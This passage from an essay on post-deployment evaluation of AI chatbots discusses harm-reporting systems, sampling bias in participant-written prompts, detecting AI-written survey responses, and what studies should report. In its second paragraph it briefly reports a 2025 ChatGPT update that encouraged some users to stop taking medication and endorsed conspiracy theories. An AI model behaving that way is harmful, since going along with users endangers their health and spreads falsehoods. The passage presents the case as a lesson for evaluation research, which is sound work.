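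*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience, and that an organisation should combine the reports and act when a pattern appears. Those affected could include people who don't use the system themselves, such as patients whose doctor uses AI to take notes, people whose bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, or people whose relatives follow a chatbot's advice about what to say.

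Open reporting can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI hadn't identified the problem before release, and it withdrew the update about a week later, after users complained online. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that social media works best for problems likely to go viral, so they want a dedicated reporting system. A chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to carers might never attract enough attention on social media.

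Reports can't show how common a problem is unless researchers know how many people used the system without trouble. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects partly deals with this by comparing the number of reports with the number that would be expected anyway. Open systems are also easy targets for fake submissions. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, which describes how AI-generated responses affected an online survey, lists warning signs such as email addresses that follow one pattern and a surprising number of people claiming to belong to very under-represented groups. The second sign is a problem for anyone who wants to hear from such groups, because checks meant to catch impostors will also affect real members.

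An evaluation could use open reports to find new kinds of scenario, records of use to see how common each kind is, and recruited participants to judge the answers.

### Representative people with unrepresentative problems

A representative sample of people doesn't guarantee a representative sample of their problems, even if they write about them openly. Suppose a company wants to know how good its chatbot's advice is across all the requests it gets in a year. It recruits 1,000 people who perfectly match its user base, and each writes about one problem they have taken to the chatbot. Fifty of them look after a parent with dementia, the same share as in the whole user base.

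Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 are carers, and everyone writes the same number of scenarios for a study. Each carer asks the chatbot for advice 100 times a year, always about care, while everyone else asks 10 times a year about other things. Carers therefore send 5,000 of the group's 14,500 requests, or 34%, but write only 5% of the scenarios. If the chatbot scores 50 on care and 80 on everything else, its average is 78.5 over the study's scenarios but 69.7 over the group's actual requests.

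Reweighting by age or income wouldn't correct this. The company could instead ask each participant how often the problem comes up and give frequent problems more weight, although people may not remember accurately. The 78.5 figure would be right if the company wanted each user to count equally.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge a set of participant-written prompts only if they know how researchers collected and cleaned it. Xu and Malkin complain that papers largely gloss over such checks. Among the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI-written answers, 25 had excluded some, 12 had kept some with a label, and six had kept some without any special treatment. A useful report would cover:

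- recruitment, including the platform, dates, countries, languages and any minimum approval rate
- hourly pay, based on how long people took rather than how long the researchers expected
- the exact instructions, any examples that participants saw, and what they were told about publication
- how many people and prompts the researchers excluded, at what stage and for what reason
- each check for AI use, the share of participants it flagged, and the share of known human writers it flags by mistake
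- the average and largest number of prompts per writer

Researchers should also report the main results with and without the participants they suspect of using AI. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the suspected AI responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference from the in-person group was no longer statistically significant.
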